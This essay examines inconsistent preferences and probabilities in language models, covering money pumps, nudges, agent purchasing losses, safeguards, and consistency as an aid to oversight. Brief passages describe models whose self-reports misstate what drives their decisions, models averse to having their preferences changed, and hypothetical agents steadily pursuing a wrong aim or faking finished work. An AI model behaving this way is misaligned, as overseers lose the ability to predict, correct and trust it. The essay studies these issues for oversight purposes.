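Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, made similar calculations for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models' answers were close to consistent when every question had the same format. When the format changed, or a question was about the negation of a claim, the guaranteed profit rose to as much as 15 cents per $1 staked.

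Dragonevskiy also shows how accurate prediction of text can produce this problem. Suppose a model learns from two authors who write equally often. One always asserts a claim and writes formally 80% of the time, while the other always denies it and writes informally 80% of the time. A model that predicts their writing perfectly will assign the claim 80% probability after a formal question and 20% after an informal one. A trader can then ask informally, buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents, and sell it back for 80 cents after asking formally.

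The model correctly learned from its training data that the style is evidence of who is writing. But customers choose how to word their questions, and that choice is not evidence about whether the claim is true. More data of the same kind would not remove the gap.

Some calculated losses are very small. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at various prices. Economists score such choices by how much they must shrink the budgets in their analysis to remove every contradiction. A score of 1 normally means no shrinking is needed. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, which corresponds to wasting less than 0.3% of the budget. However, choices between two goods give a model few opportunities to contradict itself.

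### A limit on what a trader can take

Profit per dollar staked does not show how much of its total wealth a model could lose. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* gives a limit for models whose forecasts shift predictably:

largest share of wealth lost for certain = D / (1 + D)

D is the largest difference, for any event, between the model's current probability and the average probability it expects to give after the next piece of news. In the earlier bookmaker example, the model's probability for an event was 60% before the news and averaged 50% after it, so D is 0.1 and the limit is about 9.1%.

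The bookmaker's bets show how this share can arise. The model loses 10 cents on them, but it also owes whatever the ticket is worth after the news, which could be as much as $1. If it must hold enough cash to cover that, it needs $1.10 at the start, so the 10-cent loss is 9.1% of its starting cash.

D can't exceed 1, so a trader can never take more than half of the model's wealth in one round. Small losses can still add up. If D is 0.01, the limit is about 1% per round, but a model that lost that share in each of 100 rounds without correcting its forecasts would lose about 63% of its wealth.

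This limit does not apply directly to preference reversals, which involve a conflict between choices and prices, not between present and future forecasts. The paper's experiments also tested statistical models that choose which data to collect, not language models that trade. Inconsistency often changed which data a model chose, but how much that change worsened the results depended mainly on the model's accuracy. An inconsistency that affects every option equally does not change the ranking, so it causes no loss.

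### From a possible pump to an actual loss

A trader can profit from a money pump only if the model accepts every trade. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper (2025) observed that models' inconsistent probabilities and intransitive preferences can be exploited directly with Dutch books and money pumps. This shows the models are vulnerable, but not that any model paid at each step of a pump. A model that could see the earlier trades might notice that it was about to buy back something it had just sold.

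Seeing earlier answers does seem to help. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would get a rating of 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They checked three rules:

- The probabilities of a complete set of alternatives should add up to 100%.
- A rating of 90% or higher should be at least as likely as a rating of 95% or higher.
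- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

The researchers tested each rule in ten scenarios. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, a trader could have constructed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

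These are still calculated losses, but the same study also measured how poor handling of probabilities affected performance on two tasks. Models had to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, or classify an invented protein by choosing laboratory tests. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right answer was more than 30 percentage points below an ideal reasoner's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner on the easier version of the protein task.

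Poor updating therefore led to worse results in these experiments. But in the protein task, the models had all the probabilities they needed and failed to calculate the answer, which is different from having inconsistent preferences.

### Nudges

Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, used a task closer to shopping, in which the model chooses among options with different payoffs and can pay for information before deciding. The researchers marked one option as the default, suggested an option, highlighted some of the information, or used nudges that a theory of human decision-making predicted would work best. In an earlier paper on the task, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), suggestions came either before or after the model's choice.

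Weak cues that slightly shifted people's choices had far larger effects on the models, sometimes improving their payoffs and sometimes reducing them. Models also sometimes paid too much for information or ignored information they already had. Asking them to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human choices, did not reliably solve the problem. Some recent reasoning models were about as sensitive to cues as people, but only in some configurations and with substantial computation.

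This is better evidence of practical losses than a calculated Dutch book, because the models' choices changed the payoffs they received. It is less clear whether inconsistent preferences caused the losses. If a model picks a worse option only because it is labeled "default", its choice does not follow from a stable ranking of payoffs. But a model can also follow a bad suggestion because it treats the suggestion as evidence of which option is better. In that case, its preferences may be consistent, and it may have just relied on a bad source.

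A nudge can also make a model lose money without a money pump, which takes a series of trades. If a website marks its most profitable product as the default, a model swayed by defaults may overpay in a single purchase.

### Buying and bargaining for someone else

A model that buys for a user can be consistent and still overpay. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of hotel rooms that cost HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night and differed in features such as the view, the floor and whether the guest could cancel.

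The researchers fitted a formula that scores a hotel room, with each feature raising the score and a higher price lowering it. They measured a model's willingness to pay for a feature as the price increase that would cancel the feature's effect on the score. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro were generally willing to pay more than the guests in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. The amounts rose when the prompt described a business traveler or listed expensive past choices, and fell when it described a student or listed cheap ones.

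These changes may be what users want, since a student and a business traveler have different budgets. Paying more than the guests in the earlier study isn't inconsistent either. A model that doesn't know a user would pay only HK$200 extra for a harbor view might always be willing to pay HK$500. It could then waste up to HK$300 a night without ever contradicting itself.

Several smaller models instead tended to pick the first room listed, whatever its features. A hotel could exploit this by listing its most expensive room first. Here the inconsistency itself causes the loss, because the model would have chosen the other room if the hotel had reversed the order.

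Losses in bargaining can also have different causes. Suppose the owner of the small business asks a model to sell the lead that has a 20% chance of becoming a $1,400 job, and so is worth $280 on average. If the model immediately accepts $285 from a buyer who would have paid $350, it has bargained badly. If it accepts $150 because the buyer falsely claims that the customer has lost interest, it has been gullible. If the buyer knows that the customer has just decided to go ahead, even a perfectly consistent seller who didn't know this would sell the lead for much less than $1,400. But if the model refuses $260 in one session and accepts $240 in another, with the same information and the same need for cash, its preferences have changed for no good reason.

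The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests a way to tell whether a loss comes mainly from inconsistency. In arguments about sure losses, the trader is a bookie "who doesn't know more than the agent herself". If a trader needs a lie or private information to profit, inconsistency is probably not the main problem.

| What happens | Main cause of the loss | Would consistent preferences prevent it? |
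|---|---|---|
| A trader sells the model one bet for $5, swaps it for the other and buys that one for $4 | Choices and prices conflict | Yes |
| A buyer asks for a price in ten sessions and accepts the lowest | Prices vary between sessions | Yes, if they hold across sessions |
| The model picks a worse room because the website calls it the default | Sensitivity to labels, or misplaced trust | Only if trust is not the cause |
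| The model pays HK$500 for a view that the user values at HK$200 | Missing information about the user | No |
| The model accepts the first offer from a buyer who would pay more | Weak bargaining | No |
| The model sells cheaply because it believes a lie | Gullibility | No |

The accounts of a business would usually show only that its model had sold something too cheaply. To find the cause, the business would need a record of the information the model had and the offers it received. It could then repeat the decision with one irrelevant detail changed, such as the order of the options. Inconsistency probably contributed to the loss if the decision changed, but the business should look for another cause if the model made the same poor decision every time.

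### When small losses add up

A preference reversal between two gambles of nearly equal value costs little if the model only has to choose one. In one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's pairs, the bets had expected values of $3.95 and $3.94. Someone who always chose the worse bet would lose one cent per choice on average, or $100 over 10,000 choices. Larger mistakes of this kind seem rare, since the models in the reversal experiment seldom gave inconsistent answers when one bet was clearly better.

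Binding prices are more dangerous. In the money pump that starts with a $5 purchase and ends with a $4 sale, the model loses the $1 difference between its prices every cycle, even if the two bets have the same expected value. After 10,000 cycles, it would lose $10,000.

A model can also lose money if its prices vary at random, even if they are right on average. Suppose it prices the $280 lead anywhere between $240 and $320, with every price in that range equally likely. A buyer who asks once will pay $280 on average. A buyer who asks in ten separate sessions and accepts the lowest price will pay about $247 on average (240 + 80/11). The buyer needs to know that the prices vary, but doesn't need to know anything about the model's preferences.

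The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* considers why clear cases of people being money-pumped are hard to find. A money pump may require conditions that are too specific, or earn too little per trade to be worth the effort. People may also be good at spotting this kind of exploitation and warning others.

The last two explanations are weaker for software. An automated trader could make thousands of small trades cheaply, and a model that starts each session without a record of earlier ones can't notice that it is repeating trades from those sessions. The first explanation still has some force, because a trader can exploit a model only if it can make binding trades, has few safeguards and keeps the same weakness for long enough.

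Losses can also recur across customers. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites early evidence that AI agents concentrate their purchases on a few products and that a model update can substantially change sellers' market shares. If many shoppers use the same model, a seller who finds a label that makes it overpay can use that label on all of them. A loss of 20 cents on each of a million purchases would total $200,000, although no shopper would have much reason to complain.

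### Practical defenses

A record of past prices and trades is the most direct defense against contradictions between sessions. Results from Filbry and colleagues suggest that models can use such a record, and the researchers recommend that AI systems for science keep an explicit record of their beliefs. Similarly, when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, inconsistency fell almost to zero.

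The record has to cover every session that trades with the same money. Otherwise a trader could get around it by opening several accounts or approaching several employees. Andrews and Sarkar found that including data on two stocks in a prompt made answers less consistent even when the questions concerned only one of them, so a short list of prices and trades may work better than a long transcript. If the first recorded price is too low, a model that sticks to it will keep losing money even though it is consistent.

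A business can also have its model buy at lower prices than it sells. Dragonevskiy restates the result that a model can avoid a sure loss if at least one consistent set of probabilities lies between its buying and selling prices. The guaranteed profit that Andrews and Sarkar calculate is the distance from the model's stated probabilities to the nearest consistent set, so the model can avoid a sure loss by buying at least that far below its stated probabilities and selling at least that far above them.

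For GPT-OSS-120B, that distance averaged only 0.21 cents on a $1 ticket, but the worst cases required more than 1 cent. Mistral Small 3.2 would have needed about 20 cents on average. For an event with a 50% probability, it would then buy only at 30 cents or less and sell only at 70 cents or more, so it would miss most worthwhile trades. An irrelevant note could also make a previously sufficient distance too small.

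Spending limits cap the damage, but how well they do so depends on whether they apply to purchases or net losses. Suppose a business lets its model spend up to $500 a day. In the money pump with the two bets, each cycle requires a $5 purchase and loses $1, so the trader can complete 100 cycles and take $100 before the model reaches its limit. If the business instead stops trading after a net loss of $20, the trader can complete only 20 cycles. But a limit on losses can also stop a model that has made good decisions and had bad luck. A trader can also come back the next day unless someone investigates.

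The rule that blocks any return to an earlier position on worse terms would stop the simple money pump after at most one cycle, even if the model still counted as irrational by Gustafsson's standard.

Before the model's prices become binding, a program could check them against one another using Andrews and Sarkar's method. For sales leads, a simpler check would compare the model's choices with its prices and send any conflict to the owner. That review is worthwhile only if it costs less than the loss it prevents, which is unlikely for a one-cent difference between two bets but plausible for a price that thousands of customers will see.

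These defenses help much less against lies, missing information and weak bargaining. The model can't learn from a price list that a customer has just decided to place an order, or from a perfect record of past trades that a buyer would have paid more. A minimum selling price would have prevented the $150 sale, but only if the owner had set it before the buyer lied.

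## Whether consistent models are easier to predict and oversee

Consistency may be useful even in a model that never trades, because people have to anticipate what the model will do and notice when it goes wrong. According to the argument from trust, they can't do this if its choices in one case don't help predict its choices in the next. Overseers may have to rely on a model's past choices, what it says about its beliefs and aims, or answers that nobody can check yet.

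### Predicting choices from other choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single scale of value could predict a model's choices. They assembled 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

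The researchers gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose the values that best fitted the answers:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The function Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and it converts a difference in utility into a probability. The probability is 50% when two events have the same average utility and about 84% when the difference equals the denominator.

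These utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three events, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes. The utilities also helped predict answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

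The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign that a model can rank more of its options. But their prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so a model that could not rank two events had no way to show it.

A scale fitted to a model's choices can reveal preferences that don't show up in its answers to direct questions. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own well-being above a middle-class American's. The researchers warn that the same model may deny favoring one country's people when asked directly.

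The exact ratios deserve some caution because they depend heavily on the fitted curve. The researchers modeled the utility of N lives in a country as a × ln(N) + b. If a is 1 for two countries, a tenfold exchange rate implies a gap of 2.3 between their values of b. If a is only 0.1, because the number of lives has little effect on the model's preferences, a gap of 0.23 produces the same rate. A slight preference between countries could then look like a very unequal valuation of lives.

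### Improving an option step by step

A scale that fits one set of choices may still fail when the options change. Ajayi and colleagues tested this by turning outcomes from the same list into "ladders" of seven versions, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above. A ladder about a recession, for example, would run from the deepest recession to the mildest. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was a clear improvement. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed every check.

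Each model compared all seven versions with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, making each comparison 20 times. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement as that statement improved. The researchers counted a curve as fully ordered if it never fell.

On average, 59.5% of curves were fully ordered. The share ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Models that compared two versions directly picked the better one 97% of the time, so confusion about the ladders does not explain the failures.

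Reasoning raised the share of fully ordered curves in all three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Fully ordered, reasoning off | Fully ordered, reasoning on | Clear upward trend, reasoning off | Clear upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

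Size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues' results suggest. Mini was more consistent than the standard model in both settings, and Nano with reasoning was more consistent than the standard model without it. But in GLM-4.5's hybrid version, reasoning reduced the share of fully ordered curves from 79.5% to 70.7%.

A single different answer out of 20 can make a curve dip and fail the measure. But a flat curve passes, so a model that always picked the first option would get a perfect score. The researchers showed each pair equally often in both orders, so this model would choose the ladder's statement exactly half the time at every step.

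Flat curves may explain part of the improvement from reasoning. The share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend fell in all three models when reasoning was on (last two columns of the table). A flat curve is not necessarily a fault, since a sensible model will reject all seven versions on the ladder if the other statement describes something much better than any of them.

The more useful test for an overseer is whether known choices predict unknown ones. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80% of the pairs, using only the step on the ladder and the identity of the other statement, and predicted the remaining 20%. Their score is the chance that the formula gave a higher probability to a random answer in favor of the ladder's statement than to a random answer against it. Guessing would score 50%. The formula averaged 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled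 the steps.

More consistent models, meaning those with a larger share of fully ordered curves, were usually easier to predict (a correlation of 0.81). Reasoning improved the predictions by 1 to 9 points in all six models that the researchers tested with and without it. But a model can be fairly predictable without being fully consistent. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored 79.4%, although only about one in ten of its curves was fully ordered.

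The predictions covered new pairs from familiar ladders, which is easier than predicting what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Reasoning also affects much besides consistency, so the experiment can't show that consistency itself made the models easier to predict. Since the models made choices but never set prices, the results also do not show how much an overseer would gain from fewer preference reversals.

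Consistency can also be high on average but low in some areas. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species were fully ordered, but only 39% of those about personal freedom were. These figures are rough because they come from four and three ladders, respectively.

### Do a model's statements explain its decisions?

Overseers rarely have thousands of a model's past choices to study. They can more easily ask the model what it believes and what it is trying to achieve, but this works only if its answers match what it does.

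In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four kinds of medical cases: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. In one session, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

The main test works without knowing how heavily the model weighs each kind of mistake. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of heart disease for many patients, some of whom have it. If it diagnoses the sick patients more often than the healthy ones, its decisions must reflect information that the 30% leaves out, so the stated probability can't be the whole belief behind them.

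All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but often only mildly. In several cases, knowing the patient's true condition improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1%. The largest improvement was 23%, for DeepSeek-R1 on childhood fever. The stated probabilities were still informative, because a higher probability almost always made a model more likely to diagnose the condition than to rule it out. The only clear exception was Llama 4 Scout on diabetes.

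The researchers also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another, for example whether the overall probability of an illness equaled the weighted average of its probabilities for different groups of patients. Models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well did not always do better on this check, so a single consistency score could mislead an overseer.

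Models described their priorities less reliably than their beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked the same models how they weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a refusal to decide. They also estimated these costs from the models' decisions. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are:

- diagnosing the illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
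- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed illness
- declining to decide: a fixed cost

Suppose a model reports that missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving aside refusals, it should diagnose the illness in any patient whose probability of having it is above 10%. If its decisions imply that a miss is only three times as bad, it will diagnose only patients above 25%. An overseer who believed the report would wrongly expect it to diagnose every patient between 10% and 25%.

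The models did tend to exaggerate how much weight they gave to a missed illness. The table shows how often their decisions matched the best action according to each set of costs:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
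| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some models also declined to decide in almost every case, which makes their decisions easy to fit. Even so, the models' own reports predicted their decisions poorly. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general barely helped, and the reports then matched 28% to 60% of decisions.

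As the last column shows, a model's decisions fitted a single set of costs much better when the prompt reminded it of the probability it had given earlier. But the reminder also changed those costs, making the models less willing to decline. An overseer who added the reminder would get a more predictable model with somewhat different priorities.

Telling a model which priorities to use was only partly effective. The costs implied by its decisions usually moved toward those in the instruction, but they moved away in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Giving models the true probabilities also changed their implied costs. When Yamin and colleagues predicted the benefit of this correction by assuming that the costs would stay the same, their predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual benefit (−0.26). The correlation rose to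 0.75 when they re-estimated the costs from the new decisions.

When a model's decisions don't match the priorities it reports, the inconsistency resembles a preference reversal. Removing either kind of inconsistency would help an overseer who can ask the model questions but can't observe many of its decisions.

Studies of older models found similar gaps, though their evidence is weaker. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers about general principles with their choices in specific scenarios. The share of answers favoring a principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Not all of these changes are contradictions. For example, one general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the scenarios had the model play a character and choose a partner for itself in that role.

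In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred the values of five small models from short decisions about everyday dilemmas, and again from the order of the arguments in longer answers. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. The order of arguments may partly reflect writing style, although the prompt asked for the most important values first. Still, an overseer who tests a model with multiple-choice questions may learn little about the advice it gives in longer answers.

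### Catching errors without knowing the right answer

Checking for consistency can also help overseers find mistakes in answers they can't verify directly. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing very capable systems in this way. Nobody knows who will win an election in 2028, but if a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 70% chance of not winning, it must have made a mistake. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both failed simple checks of this kind.

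Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten such checks. As in Andrews and Sarkar's study, the score for each violation is a trader's guaranteed profit, here in a standard kind of prediction market. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the score is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The score is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failure. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057. The same gap scores higher near 0% or 100%, where a small change in probability can mean a large change in the odds.

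OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check on opposites for 58% of questions from prediction markets. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but the strength of this relationship varied widely between checks. The check that best tracked accuracy was whether the probability of A times the probability of B given A equaled the probability of both. Failures on it correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

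Consistency and accuracy are probably related partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. To test whether consistency itself improves accuracy, Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent on a chosen check. The forecasts improved on that check, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

A forecaster can pass some consistency checks without any information about the events. If it always answers 50%, it gives the same probability to two versions of a question, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. It would fail the check on A and B, because it would give 50% to both happening when its other answers imply 25% (50% of 50%). Using many different checks makes it harder to pass by accident, but even full consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

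A model that fails a consistency check has given at least one wrong answer, though passing the check proves very little. A preference reversal is similarly a sign that a model's answers need closer examination. Training a model to pass such checks could remove that sign without correcting the underlying mistake.

### Consistency with the wrong aim

A consistent aim helps overseers predict what a system will pursue, but not necessarily how. Suppose a purchasing assistant always tries to order from one supplier, whether or not this is good for the business. After enough orders, the owner can predict which supplier the assistant will choose next. But the assistant might justify one order by the price, another by the delivery time and a third by a technical risk that the owner has never heard of. The owner still has to find the flaw in each argument, which becomes harder as the assistant becomes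 more capable.

An erratic assistant would sometimes choose a better supplier and might do less damage, but the owner would find it harder to work out what was wrong. Consistency can therefore help a model pursue a bad aim more effectively while also making that aim easier to identify. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices, which showed that it valued lives unequally, would have been much less informative if those choices had followed no pattern.

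Strong preferences may also make a model less willing to accept new ones. Mazeika and colleagues presented the models with futures in which one of their preferences had been reversed. Larger models tended to be more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers say these choices about hypothetical futures don't show that current models actively resist such changes.

A model's preferences can also shift together and remain nearly as consistent as before. Tak and colleagues tried to induce emotions in models by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations. With reasoning and no induced emotion, Qwen3-4B took a gamble almost exactly when its expected value exceeded the sure amount. It almost never gambled when the prompt induced fear, and anger made it gamble more, even when the gamble was worth less than the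 sure amount. Changing the activations had milder effects, and the model's choices still depended on the payoffs.

These emotions reduced compliance with the axioms only slightly, so an overseer who monitored only a model's consistency score might miss how much its choices had changed.

The reasoning that improved models' consistency also made them more sensitive to induced emotions. Without reasoning, the emotions often changed the tone of an answer more than the decision. In the researchers' example of the prompting method, the model works out that the gamble has the higher expected value, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. If this example is representative, the model is following an instruction, which is often what its principal wants. The danger is greater if the instruction comes from someone else, for example in a document the model reads while working. The detailed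 results come mostly from one small model, so larger models may respond differently.

### How capable models fail

How much overseers should worry about a steadily pursued wrong aim depends on how capable models tend to fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that on difficult tasks their failures are likely to be erratic. They had models repeat the same tasks, usually at least 30 times, and divided the error into two parts:

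error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

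Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models reason longer about hard questions, which explains part of this result. But when the researchers compared repeated attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning still had a larger share of error from variance, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

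This may be compatible with the finding that reasoning makes choices more consistent, because the comparisons are different. Ajayi and colleagues and Tak and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off. When Hägele and colleagues allowed models more reasoning, the variance share also fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The share rose in attempts where a model happened to reason for longer than usual, which may be a sign that the model was struggling.

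Larger models were not always less erratic. As Qwen3 models increased in size, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models increased in size, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

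Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results only partly support this, because they measure the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If squared bias falls from 60 to 2 and variance from 40 to 8, the variance share rises from 40% to 80%, even though the model is much less erratic.

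The tasks also had clear targets, and the researchers believe that training had not given the models a seriously wrong objective for these tasks. They acknowledge that if developers train a model toward the wrong objective, the resulting bias could dominate as it becomes more capable. The measure could also miss an aim that the tests don't cover. A coding agent that cared only about making its work look finished might fail different tests on each attempt, so its errors would be measured as variance even though its aim stayed the same.

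Overseers can partly separate systematic errors from random ones by asking a model the same question several times. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Errors that remain after averaging are therefore more likely to be systematic. This works for questions that a model can answer again, but not for an agent that has already sent a payment or deleted a file.

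## What training against reversals would change

A developer could train a model to have fewer preference reversals by penalizing it whenever its choices and prices disagreed. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from experiments that trained models for other kinds of consistency and from experiments on people in which reversals became less common.

### Penalties that need no right answers

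*Revealed Rationality* proposes asking a model many invented questions and penalizing it to the extent that its answers conflict. The penalty falls to zero only if some set of beliefs, some utility function, or both could explain all the answers. The developer doesn't need to know the right answers or decide which preferences the model should have.

The proposal includes three penalties. The first, for inconsistent probabilities, is the guaranteed profit that Andrews and Sarkar later calculated for 15 models. The second applies to purchases on a budget, and the third to how a model divides money among investments that pay out in different circumstances.

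The test for purchases uses the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If an agent buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much as the second. The agent violates GARP if, on another occasion, it buys the second basket when the first would have cost less. The rule also applies when the two baskets are linked by a chain of purchases.

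Suppose a purchasing assistant has $100 to spend on paper and ink each week, and the business's needs stay the same:

| | Paper, per box | Ink, per cartridge | Purchase | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $10 | $20 | 2 boxes, 4 cartridges | $80 |
| Week 2 | $20 | $10 | 4 boxes, 2 cartridges | $80 |

In week 1, the assistant could have bought week 2's basket and had $20 left for more supplies, so it must prefer week 1's basket. In week 2, it could have bought week 1's basket and had money left over, so it must also prefer week 2's basket. No utility function that values having more supplies fits both purchases.

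The efficiency index measures how bad the conflict is. It is the largest share of the budget we can count as available without finding a contradiction. Here the conflict disappears once we ignore any alternative that costs $80 or more, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. If week 1's basket had cost $95 in week 2, the index would be 0.95, because removing one of the two comparisons is enough to resolve the conflict.

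The index can miss a violation if an alternative costs exactly the whole budget. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random makes such ties practically impossible.

The assistant could avoid the penalty by buying four boxes and three cartridges in week 1, and three boxes and four cartridges in week 2. Each basket would have cost $110 in the other week. But spending everything on paper every week would also avoid the penalty, even if the printer had no ink. Andrews therefore recommends the penalties only as a supplement to other training.

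The effect of training also depends on the choice of axioms. The investment penalty requires the model to act on a single set of probabilities, so it would punish a preference for known odds, as in Ellsberg's urn. Andrews notes that tests for weaker axioms exist, and a developer could use those to permit this preference.

None of the three penalties compares a model's choice between two gambles with the prices it sets for them. A model could therefore score zero on all three and still have preference reversals, unless the developer also penalized those.

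### What training and prompting have achieved

*Revealed Rationality* reports no training runs, but Dragonevskiy trained models with a similar penalty for inconsistent probabilities. In the first experiment, a control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned only to answer factual questions. Another version was also penalized by the profit a trader could make from its answers about a claim and its negation, or about the same claim in two formats.

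The penalty nearly eliminated the profit from negations, but in two of the four runs the model became consistent without its probabilities tracking which claims were true. A model can do this by giving every claim a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme probabilities that agree with one another but not with the facts.

Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for probabilities that were far from the known truth, and repeated the training ten times:

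| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's profit from negations (median) | 23.7 cents | 28.2 cents | 0.15 cents |
| Trader's profit from different formats (mean) | 9.7 cents | 11.6 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

(Profits are per $1 staked.)

Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The truth penalty alone cut the profit from negations to 11.8 cents but did not reduce the profit from different formats, so the trader penalty was responsible for the reduction across formats. In one of four runs at 7 billion parameters, the model lost most of its factual accuracy, although changing the penalty weights prevented this in a small follow-up.

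These experiments show that training can make a model's probabilities more consistent without making them less accurate, provided that something else ties them to the truth. A probability can be checked against the facts, but when two sales leads have the same expected value, only the preferences of the model or its principal can determine which is better.

Other training has also improved probability judgments. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the predictions of a program that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. The models improved greatly, and the gains carried over to new tasks. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for forecasting real events well, and its forecasts became more consistent even though the training did not target consistency.

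Prompts have helped less. Bini and colleagues tested an instruction to act as a rational investor, and it had only a modest effect. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its budget choices substantially less consistent.

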